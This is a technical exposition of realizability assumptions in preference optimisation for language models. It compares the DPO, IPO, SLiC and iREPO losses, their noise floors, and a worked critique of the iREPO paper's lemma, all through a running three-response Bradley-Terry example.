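# Realizability in preference optimisation: when a training loss can reach zero and what that guarantees about alignment

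## Preference data, reward models and the losses trained on them

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between possible answers. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. After many thousands of these choices, an algorithm adjusts the model to write more responses like the ones annotators picked. Developers rely on preference optimisation for qualities such as tone and clarity, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Theorists have tried to prove that the trained model agrees with the people who made the choices. Their proofs often assume that the problem is realizable, which roughly means that some setting of the model's parameters brings the training objective as low as it can go. This assumption involves the data, the reward function assumed to explain the annotators' choices, the model, and the loss that connects them, so this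 section introduces those first.

### Comparisons and the population behind them

Theorists treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. In the standard set-up, an engineer samples two responses to a prompt from a starting model, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. This gives a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

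In practice, preferences are collected through several interfaces, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response, while the five-point scale of the LMArena leaderboard allows ties. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two completions side by side. Some pairs need no annotator. For example, a correct solution to a maths problem is ranked above an incorrect one, and a response that obeys an instruction to write in lowercase is ranked above one sampled without that instruction. Nearly everyone then reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser, which discards how strong the preference was. The label also records only which response is better, and every response on offer may be wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human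 Feedback*.

The responses in preference data need not come from the model being trained. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation models on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by several other models.

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) captures this disagreement in the population preference P*(y ≻ y'|x), the probability that a person drawn at random from the population prefers y to y' on prompt x. All the randomness comes from who is asked, so each recorded label favours y with probability P*(y ≻ y'|x).

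Nobody observes P* directly. An estimate of it is the fraction of a panel of h annotators that chose y, which *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) writes as P^h. This vote share approaches P* as the panel grows, but slowly. If two thirds of a population prefer y, the vote share from a panel of nine will typically be off by about 0.16.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A table of P* values for every pair of responses would be enormous. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces it with one number per response. It assumes that some reward function r* exists for which

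P*(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any real number to a probability, and zero to 1/2. Equivalently, the model gives each response a strength exp(r*), and one response beats another with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with strengths in the ratio 4:2:1, then A beats B in 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 of comparisons. B also beats C in 2/3 of comparisons, and A beats C in 4/5. The odds multiply along the chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

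The rewards here are log 4, log 2 and 0, or about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. They could equally be 11.39, 10.69 and 10, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats such functions as equivalent.

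### Fitting a reward, then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classic form, has two stages. The first trains a reward model, a network r_φ that assigns a score to each response, by minimising

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

averaged over the labelled pairs. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bradley-Terry population with rewards r_φ would have produced the observed choice, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation.

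The second stage trains the policy to score well under that reward without moving too far from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the objective, to be as large as possible, is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with y drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a policy free to chase reward would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Engineers usually maximise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation.

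On paper one can solve it outright. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, exactly when π = π*. So the optimum is π*, the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. When r is the true reward r*, π* ∝ π_ref exp(r*/β).

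In the running example, suppose the reference gives each response probability 1/3 and β = 1. The optimal policy is then (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), with an objective value of log(7/3), about 0.85. The reference itself scores 0.69. A policy that always answers A scores only 0.29, because its expected reward is 0.69 higher than the reference's but its KL penalty is log 3, about 1.10. The optimal policy therefore spreads probability over all three responses, even though A is favoured over each of the others. A smaller β puts more probability on A: about 76% at β = 1/2, compared with 45% at β = 2.

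The last step of the argument sets π equal to π*, which is valid only if the policy class contains π*. Rafailov and colleagues state the result for "a general non-parametric policy class", and Azar and colleagues prove it over all probability distributions on a finite set. In both cases the policy may be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to represent every distribution.

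### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two stages. It uses the closed form backwards. Take the logarithm of the formula for π*, now with the true reward r*, and solve for the reward:

r*(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

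P*(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))).

The left side of the equation now contains the population's preferences, and the right side contains only policies. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the trainable policy π_θ, with network parameters θ, and fits θ to the labels by maximum likelihood. Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives the algebra line by line, followed by four lines of code for the loss.

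The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward. Any policy that gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. In the example, the policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) gives A, B and C implicit rewards of log(12/7), log(6/7) and log(3/7), or about 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, about 0.85, so the differences between responses are the same under both rewards.

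Substituting π_θ for π* relies on the same freedom again. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is, up to a per-prompt constant, the implicit reward of some policy, so searching over policies is as general as searching over rewards. The theorem applies only if that policy is available. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original derivation assumed tabular rewards and policies, where each prompt-response pair has its own freely adjustable number.

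A policy's implicit rewards determine an implied preference probability for each pair of responses. This probability is σ of the difference between the two rewards, which is the right-hand side of the last formula with π_θ in place of π*. Its distance from P* is usually measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. A comparison has only two outcomes, so for probabilities p and q of "the first response wins" the distance is |p − q|. In the example, a policy still equal to its reference has implicit rewards of zero and an implied probability of 1/2 for every pair. Its total variation distance from P* is 1/6 on the pairs A-B and B-C and 3/10 on A-C. For the policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), the distance is zero on all three pairs.

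### Four losses on one quantity

DPO was soon one of many such methods. Write u for the implicit reward difference of a labelled pair, winner minus loser:

u = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO and two of its main rivals each apply a different function to u. Binary classification uses all three functions as smooth or convex substitutes for counting errors. In preference optimisation, an error is a pair that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Le and colleagues added a loss with a different kind of target. The table gives all four losses and their values for a comparison that A won against B when the policy is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), so that u = log 2. The winner's vote share is written s.

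| Method | Loss for one pair | Value at u = log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(u) | 0.405 |
| IPO (squared distance to a constant) | (u − 1/2)² | 0.037 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − u) | 0.307 |
| iREPO (squared distance to log-odds) | (u − log(s/(1 − s)))² | 0 if s = 2/3 |

The logistic loss always decreases as u grows, whereas the hinge loss decreases only until u = 1 and is constant after that.

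Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) so that it would not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. In their objective, the policy maximises its average win rate against a fixed distribution of responses instead of a reward, still minus the KL penalty. The constant 1/2 arises because each label enters their calculation twice, once in the order winner-loser with a target of 1 and once reversed with a target of 0, and the best compromise between the two is a gap of one half. Published versions differ in scale. *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives the target as 1/(2β) because it leaves β out of the log-ratio difference. Tang and colleagues use a target of 1, which gives the same minimum as the loss in the table with β halved.

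The hinge loss had to be changed more to fit this notation. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), as Zhao and colleagues trained it, compares the raw log-probabilities of winner and loser, without a reference policy. A separate term, the ordinary next-word training loss on a target text, keeps the model near its starting point. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) divided the probabilities by those of the reference, and only with this change is the hinge a function of the implicit reward difference. Theorems about "SLiC" in the form above therefore apply to a close variant of the original algorithm.

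iREPO sets its target from the share of a panel's votes that a response wins, whereas DPO, IPO and SLiC use only which response won and so treat a pair won with 51% of the vote the same as one won with 99%. The target is the log-odds of the share. Because log-odds are the inverse of the logistic function, a share of 2/3 gives the target log 2 and a share of 4/5 gives log 4, exactly the Bradley-Terry reward differences in the example. The share must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for the target to be finite. In the algorithm itself, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a panel compares every pair. The panel in the experiments consisted of small language models trained to rank text. A Bradley-Terry fit to the votes assigns each response a strength. Le and colleagues keep the strongest and weakest responses and use the logarithm of the ratio of their strengths as the target, so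 in practice s is a fitted share and may differ a little from the raw vote share.

### Population loss and training loss

Each formula in the table gives the loss on a single pair. To train or to prove anything one has to average, and there are two averages to choose from. The training loss is the mean over the n labelled pairs in a finite dataset. The population loss is the expected value over the process that generates the data: the draw of a prompt, the draw of two responses, and the draw of an annotator. For a pair (y, y') and a loss ℓ that depends only on who won, the last of these draws contributes

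P*(y ≻ y'|x) ℓ(u) + (1 − P*(y ≻ y'|x)) ℓ(−u),

where u is now the implicit reward of y minus that of y'. The minus sign in the second term covers the annotators who preferred y'. With iREPO the vote share is already part of the target, and its idealised population version puts the log-odds of P* there instead.

Most proofs concern the population loss, which Shi and colleagues describe as the regime of infinite data, but optimisers minimise the training loss. On the pair A-B the population weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the population DPO loss is lowest at u = log 2, where the implied preference probability is 2/3. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and eight choose A. At least eight will choose A in about 30% of such panels. The weights in the training loss are then 0.8 and 0.2, and its minimum moves to u = log 4, which favours A over B as strongly as A should be favoured over C. Many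 datasets have fewer than ten votes per pair. In the 170,000 dialogues on which Rafailov and colleagues trained a chat model, each pair of responses has a single label, so the weights on any one pair are 1 and 0.

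## What it means for a preference loss to be able to reach zero

The word "realizable" comes from learning theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce it with a learner who predicts whether a papaya will taste good from its colour and softness. The learner chooses a rule h from a fixed class H. The risk L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a randomly chosen papaya. The realizability assumption is that some h* in H has L(h*) = 0.

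For this to hold, colour and softness must completely determine the taste, and H must contain a rule that captures this relationship. Suppose both conditions hold, H is finite, and the learner picks any rule that makes no mistakes on the training examples. Once the number of examples reaches log(|H|/δ)/ε, that rule has a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a class of 1,000 rules, 991 examples are enough to be 95% sure of a risk of at most 1%.

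A larger class makes the realizability assumption easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee. The class of all possible rules contains a perfect one whenever a perfect one exists. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learner that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a realizable problem on which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Two papayas of the same colour and softness may also taste different, and then no rule based on those features has zero risk. The same problem arises when annotators disagree. In the running example, where A, B and C have strengths 4:2:1, the best rule always predicts that the stronger response wins. It is wrong on 1/3 of A-B comparisons, 1/3 of B-C comparisons and 1/5 of A-C comparisons, so its risk is 0.289 if the three pairs are equally frequent. If a class contains this rule, no rule outside the class has lower risk,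 but the class still fails the textbook definition of realizability because that requires a rule with zero risk.

The noise floor of a loss is the lowest population loss that any function could reach if it could assign any number to any pair of responses. A policy's excess loss is its population loss minus the noise floor. A policy class is zero-loss realizable if one of its members has zero population loss, and well-specified if one of its members has zero excess loss. Zero-loss realizability implies well-specification because none of the four losses can be negative. The converse holds only when the noise floor is zero. Usage in the literature is looser. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "approximation error" for the lowest risk in the class, including noise, and note in a footnote that other authors use the term for the excess.

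An author who assumes that a preference loss is realizable may therefore mean that the loss itself can reach zero or that the excess loss can. The statement also leaves open whether some parameter setting reaches zero or the class only comes arbitrarily close, whether the assumption covers only the pairs in the data or all pairs, and whether the average is over the population or the training set.

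### The entropy of the labels

For DPO the difference between loss and excess loss is large. Take a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, and let q be the policy's implied preference probability. The population loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the label, and KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence vanishes only when q = p. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use this to show that minimising the population DPO loss means minimising the sum of these divergences, each weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. The noise floor of DPO is thus the average entropy of the labels, and the excess loss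 is the average divergence.

In the example, the entropies are 0.637 nats for A-B and B-C, and 0.500 for A-C (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Their average, 0.591, is the noise floor. Before training, every implied probability is 1/2 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, so perfect training lowers the loss by only 0.102. A population loss of 0.60 is within 0.01 nats of the best possible value, but someone who expected a loss near zero would mistake it for a failure.

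Under the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every label has positive entropy and the DPO loss can't reach zero. Many theorems also bound the rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) lets the true reward range from 0 to a constant R_max of at least 1. If R_max = 1, no response wins more than 73% of its comparisons against any other, and the DPO loss can't fall below 0.582. In a theorem about DPO that assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, "realizable" therefore has to mean well-specified.

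### Attaining a value and approaching it

Suppose instead that everyone prefers A to B. The entropy of that label is zero, and so is the noise floor. But the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)) is positive at every finite implicit reward difference u. It is about 0.007 at u = 5 and 0.00005 at u = 10. Zero is therefore the loss's infimum, or greatest lower bound, but the loss has no minimum. Reaching zero would require an infinite u, and so a policy that gives B a probability of exactly zero.

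The textbook writes the best risk in a class as a minimum, while Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write it as an infimum. An assumption that begins "there exists θ*" requires some parameter setting to attain the value. For the logistic loss on unanimous labels, this assumption is false for any class of policies that give every response a positive probability, however large the network. Tang and colleagues explain that when a reward can separate winners from losers perfectly, training with the logistic loss keeps pushing the predicted difference towards infinity, and that the hinge and squared losses reduce this tendency.

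A policy whose differences grow towards infinity also moves away from the optima that RLHF is meant to find. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that every KL-regularised optimum has the same support as the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). With finite rewards, the optimal policy therefore never gives zero probability to a response that the reference policy could produce.

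### Which pairs, and which average

Pairs that never occur in the data have no weight in the population loss, so a policy can have zero excess loss and still be wrong about them.

Whether a policy class is well-specified can depend on which pairs are labelled, even when the class and the population stay the same. Suppose every policy in the class gives B and C equal probability, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. If the data contain only A-B comparisons, the class is well-specified, because the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) implies the correct probability, 2/3, that A beats B. But the same policy implies 2/3 for A against C, where the true probability is 4/5, and 1/2 for B against C, where it is 2/3. If all three pairs are equally frequent, the class is misspecified, and its best member has an excess loss of 0.027.

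Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the restriction to observed pairs into their definition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They take the policy in the class with the highest expected log-likelihood and, for each pair in the dataset, compare its log-probability ratio, log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)), with the ratio needed for exact equivalence with their RLHF objective. The largest discrepancy is ε_approx, and they call the class "exactly realizable" when ε_approx = 0. For plain DPO with the limited class above, ε_approx is 0 if the data contain only A-B comparisons. With all three pairs it is log 2, about 0.69, because the log-probabilities of B and C should differ by that much but the class forces them to be equal. The error on a single pair can therefore be large even when the average excess is only 0.027 nats. Yang and colleagues assume that ε_approx is small for overparameterised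 networks but don't measure it.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) states the condition on unseen responses separately from realizability, as a "coverage" assumption that no candidate policy gives a response much more probability than the reference policy does.

Whether the loss is measured on the population or the training set matters just as much. Under the textbook assumption, h* also makes no mistakes on the training set, with probability 1, but a perfect fit to the training set does not imply a perfect fit to the population. Suppose an engineer collects one label for each of the three pairs in the example. About 82% of the time, the labels agree with some ranking, and the DPO training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero even though the population loss cannot go below 0.591. In the other 18% of cases, the labels form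 a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The three values of u then sum to zero, so no policy can bring the training loss below its starting value of 0.693.

### The floors of the four losses

The other losses have different floors. For IPO, averaging over the two possible labels of a pair gives

p(u − 1/2)² + (1 − p)(u + 1/2)² = (u − (p − 1/2))² + p(1 − p).

The squared term is zero at u = p − 1/2, so the minimum loss is p(1 − p). Tang and colleagues use a version with a target of 1, where the minimum is 4p(1 − p). In both versions, the minimum is zero only when the labels are unanimous and highest when they are evenly split.

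On a contested pair with p above 1/2, the population hinge loss falls in a straight line until u = 1, where it reaches its minimum of 2(1 − p), or twice the minority share. Beyond that point, votes for the majority response add no loss, while votes for the other response add more and more. With unanimous labels the minimum is zero, and any u of 1 or more attains it.

These floors are calculated for each pair separately, but under any policy the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. In the example, the IPO loss is lowest when the differences are 1/6 for A and B, 1/6 for B and C, and 3/10 for A and C, but the first two add up to 1/3. The hinge loss is lowest when every pair has a difference of 1, but if A and B differ by 1 and B and C differ by 1, then A and C differ by 2. So no policy reaches the floor of either loss, even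 though the population follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the policy may be any distribution. Mohri and Zhong use the term "minimizability gap" for the gap between the best average loss in a class and the average of the best losses on each pair.

Regression to the exact log-odds avoids the conflict here because its three targets are consistent (log 2 + log 2 = log 4). The policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) meets all three, so the loss is zero at finite log-odds, even though annotators disagree on every pair. The table gives population losses for the example with the three pairs equally frequent, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. In the formulas, p is the majority's share.

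| Loss | Before training | Floor for one pair | Noise floor | Lowest for any policy | At (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | When zero is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.693 | H(p) | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.591 | Only approached, with unanimous labels and infinite differences |
| Squared, binary labels (IPO) | 0.250 | p(1 − p) | 0.2015 | 0.2016 | 0.780 | Unanimous labels, and u = 1/2 on every compared pair |
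| Hinge (SLiC) | 1.000 | 2(1 − p) | 0.578 | 0.644 | 0.672 | Unanimous labels that agree with a ranking; any u of at least 1 on every pair |
| Squared, exact log-odds (iREPO) | 0.961 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finite log-odds that add up across pairs |

The IPO loss may be unable to reach zero even when annotators are unanimous. Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and annotators compare all three pairs. The loss is zero only if the difference for each pair is 1/2. But the A-C difference must be the sum of the other two, so all three can't be 1/2, and the lowest loss any policy can reach is 1/36, about 0.028. If annotators never compare A with C, the loss can reach zero.

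At (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), the IPO loss is 0.780, more than three times its value before training. This policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward, but the IPO loss is minimised at much smaller differences. A policy class may therefore contain the RLHF optimum but no policy whose IPO loss is near the lowest possible value.

The zero in the last row of the table also requires targets without noise, meaning that a pair has the same target every time it occurs. Le and colleagues define their loss with the vote share of a finite panel. Suppose one panel of nine gives A six votes against B, and another gives A seven. The targets are log 2 and log 3.5, or 0.69 and 1.25. No single u equals both, so the expected loss cannot reach zero. The best u, halfway between them, has an average loss of 0.078. Le and colleagues assume separately that the panel is large enough for its vote share to match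 the population's.

### Assumptions on the loss, the reward and the policy

Le and colleagues define realizability as a condition on the loss itself. They assume that some θ* in the parameter set makes the expected iREPO loss zero on the data distribution, and they use this assumption to prove alignment.

RLHF theory more often places the assumption on the reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes there is a parameter for which "the true reward function is linear". *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* states that "the preference signal is captured by a linear reward model on a fixed representation", and calls this kind of assumption standard. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may come from the frozen layers of a neural network. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple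 Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability". One can fit weights to any features, even when the annotators' reward is not a weighted sum of them. In that case, some error may remain however much preference data one collects.

Gopalan and colleagues call the reward r* realizable if it equals the implicit reward of some policy in the policy class. Read literally, this definition is too strict, since even the optimal policy's implicit rewards match the true ones only up to a constant for each prompt. In a worked example, Gopalan and colleagues replace the rewards (2, 3, 1) with (1, 2, 0) because both produce the same preferences. The constant matters only when a theorem uses the absolute level of a reward. For example, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* requires the policy to keep welfare above a fixed threshold,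 so the paper also has to fix the zero point of the reward.

Policy realizability means that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues write this as π*_β ∈ Π, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, writes it as π* = π_θ* for some θ*. The optimal policy in each condition depends on the objective. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which penalizes large departures from the reference more heavily. In the example with β = 1, this changes the optimum from (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) to about (0.45, 0.33, 0.22). Kallus sets a fixed limit on the divergence from the reference instead of penalizing it. A class that contains the optimum for one of these objectives may lack the optimum for another.

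Huang and colleagues call policy realizability "equivalent to reward model realizability" in their setting. The equivalence is exact, up to the constant per prompt, when the policy class consists of the optimal policies for the rewards in the reward class, under the same penalty, β and reference policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* builds its policy class this way. When the reward model and the policy are separate networks, neither reward realizability nor policy realizability implies the other. Shi and colleagues therefore write them as separate conditions, r* ∈ F and π* ∈ Π, and analyse all four combinations of true and false. They cite a system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy as an example of unequal capacity.

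DPO is well-specified if the class contains the KL-regularised optimum, π*, and the population follows the Bradley-Terry model. The optimum then implies the right probability for every pair, so every divergence in the excess loss is zero. Kallus drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and lets the probability of a preference be some unknown increasing function of the reward difference. Policy realizability still guarantees that the policy's implicit rewards and some such function together describe the preferences correctly, but DPO fixes the function as the logistic one. Suppose the rewards in the example stay the same but annotators follow the cumulative normal curve instead. The log-odds become 1.13 for A-B, 1.13 for B-C and 2.40 for A-C. Under DPO, the log-odds are differences in implicit reward, so the A-C value would have to be the sum of the other two, 2.26. No policy therefore has zero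 excess DPO loss on all three pairs, even if the class contains π*.

Conversely, whether zero excess DPO loss implies policy realizability depends on which pairs are in the data. A policy with zero excess loss has the right reward differences on every compared pair. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to a prompt, as A-B and B-C do in the example, those differences determine the reward up to a constant, and the policy must be π*. With A-B comparisons alone, the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) also has zero excess loss.

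Assuming zero excess loss for DPO also means assuming the Bradley-Terry model on the compared pairs, because a policy's implied probabilities always have that form. As long as no preference is unanimous, this is equivalent to assuming zero loss in regression to exact log-odds, since both hold exactly when σ(u) = P* on the pairs that the data distribution produces. Le and colleagues can therefore assume a loss of zero where a theorem about DPO must assume an excess loss of zero, but with exact targets both assumptions require the same of the policy class.

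## The proof that a zero loss gives matching preference probabilities

Le and colleagues derive a guarantee about preferences from a zero loss in four short steps. Their algorithm, iREPO, trains the policy by least squares. For each prompt, it fits the difference in implicit reward between the strongest and weakest responses to log(w_s/w_l), where w_s and w_l are the strengths of those responses in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes of h annotators. After each round, the trained policy writes the responses for the next round, while the reference policy stays the same.

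Equation 15 of the paper mistakenly has log(w_s/(w_s + w_l)) in place of log(w_s/w_l). For strengths of 4 and 1, the printed expression equals −0.22, but the correct target is log 4, or 1.39. The loss function itself uses the log-odds, so the error does not affect the proof.

### Three assumptions and a lemma

Let z be a prompt with two responses, u(z) the policy's implicit reward difference between them, and P^h(z) the share of the panel that prefers the first response. The loss on z is the squared difference between u(z) and the log-odds of P^h(z).

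Le and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Zero loss: some parameter setting brings the expected loss to exactly zero on the pairs that the round's data distribution produces.
- Panel: there are enough annotators for the vote share P^h to equal the population preference P*.
- Support: at some round, which the paper labels τ*, the new policy can write the same responses as the policy from the round before, which wrote the training data.

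Lemma 4.4 is about the policy that minimises the expected loss in round τ*, so it assumes unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the minimum. Its first claim is that the total variation distance between the policy's implied preference probabilities and P* is zero, on average over pairs sampled from the policy. Its second claim is that the policy maximises the KL-regularised objective when the reward is the policy's own implicit reward.

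### The four steps

The proof of the matching claim starts from the squared error. Under the zero-loss assumption the lowest possible expected loss is zero, so a policy that minimises the loss attains zero. The panel assumption lets P* take the place of P^h. With ℓ*(z) for the log-odds of P*(z), and the average running over the training pairs,

E[(u(z) − ℓ*(z))²] = 0.

Next comes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average size of an error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error:

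E|u(z) − ℓ*(z)| ≤ √E[(u(z) − ℓ*(z))²] = 0.

The third step passes from log-odds to probabilities. The slope of the logistic function σ is σ(1 − σ), which is largest at zero, where it equals 1/4. By the mean value theorem, then,

|σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b|/4

for any two numbers a and b. Put u(z) for a and ℓ*(z) for b. Since σ(u(z)) is the implied preference probability and σ(ℓ*(z)) is P*(z), the left side is the total variation distance on the pair z. Its average over the training pairs is therefore at most a quarter of zero.

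The running example, with responses A, B and C of strengths 4, 2 and 1, illustrates how loose the slope bound is. An untrained policy has u = 0 on every pair. On A-C the log-odds of P* are 1.39, so the bound is 0.35, while the true distance is 0.30. On A-B the bound is 0.173 and the true distance is 0.167.

The last step goes from the training pairs, which the previous policy generated, to the pairs that the new policy generates, which the matching claim is about. The support assumption is enough to justify this step. A distance is never negative, so if its average over the training pairs is zero, it must be zero on every pair that has positive probability under the previous policy. If both policies can generate the same responses, those pairs are also the ones that the new policy can generate. Le and colleagues instead treat the two policies as approximately equal, which is unnecessary.

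That remark also makes the middle of the proof redundant. If the average squared error is zero, then u(z) = ℓ*(z) on every pair in the support, and applying σ to both sides shows that the implied probability equals P*. The two inequalities are useful only when the loss is positive, and Le and colleagues use them again for that case in Theorem 4.5.

Their proof has 1/2 where the argument above has 1/4 because they define the total variation between two yes-or-no distributions as |p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|, or 2|p − q|, which is twice the usual value.

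### What fails without each assumption

Without the zero-loss assumption, the chain of inequalities ends at a quarter of the square root of the lowest loss in the class. In the earlier example of a limited class, where every policy gives B and C equal probability, the lowest expected loss is 0.24 if the three pairs are equally frequent. The bound is then 0.12, and the best policy's average distance from P* is 0.10, which more data or further training can't reduce.

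If the panel assumption fails, a policy can at best match the panel. A vote share from nine annotators is a multiple of 1/9, so it cannot equal the 4/5 of the population who prefer A to C. For most populations the assumption holds only in the limit of an infinite panel.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. By the law of large numbers, the vote share converges to the preferences of the population the annotators come from, but only if Le and colleagues draw them independently. In most of their experiments, the panel was nine language models, some of which were variants of one another. Two of these models agreed with the existing labels in a public preference dataset about 80% of the time. With such a panel, P* in the lemma describes the preferences of a population of language models, and how closely these match people's preferences has to be tested separately.

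To see what the support assumption does, suppose the previous policy produces only A and B. The policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) then has zero loss, but it also produces C, and its preference probabilities are wrong for both pairs that include C.

The support assumption seems easy to satisfy for language models, since a softmax output layer gives every possible text a positive probability. It can fail when engineers sample with a cut-off that removes unlikely words, as Le and colleagues did for one of the three responses to each prompt. More importantly, support is enough only when the loss is exactly zero. If the loss is small but not zero, large errors can remain on pairs that the previous policy rarely generated, so the guarantee depends on coverage.

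### The optimality claim

The optimality claim does not depend on any of the three assumptions. The derivation of DPO showed, without using preferences, annotators or training data, that any policy that can produce every response the reference can is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward.

So the claim is equally true of clearly misaligned policies. In the example, the policy (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) ranks the responses in the wrong order and implies that A beats C in only 1/5 of comparisons, against 4/5 in the population. It is still optimal for its own implicit reward, under which C is the best response. An untrained policy is also optimal, for a reward that is the same for every response. Le and colleagues describe the lemma as showing that iREPO obtains an optimal policy under ideal conditions, but this half of the lemma holds equally for any other algorithm, and even without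 training.

The matching claim leads to a more useful result, in which optimality follows from agreement with the annotators. If the population follows the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can produce every response that the reference can, then a policy that matches P* on every pair must be the optimum for the true reward r*, just as a policy with zero excess DPO loss is.

### Targets from a fit to the votes

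The lemma's target is the log-odds of the vote share, while the algorithm's target comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes on a prompt's responses, and the two can differ. Suppose nine annotators vote 6-3 for A over B, 6-3 for B over C and 8-1 for A over C. This outcome is ordinary for the example population, where 8-1 and 7-2 are the two most likely results for A against C. The first two votes imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the direct vote gives 8 to 1. The fit gives A, B and C strengths of about 5.7, 2.4 and 1, which puts the odds for A over C between those two values.

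| Pair | Vote share | Fitted probability | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A over C | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

iREPO keeps A and C and trains towards log 5.7, or 1.74, where the raw vote has log-odds of 2.08. A policy with zero loss on this pair agrees with the fit and disagrees with the vote. That is an improvement here, because the fit draws on all 27 votes and lands closer to P*.

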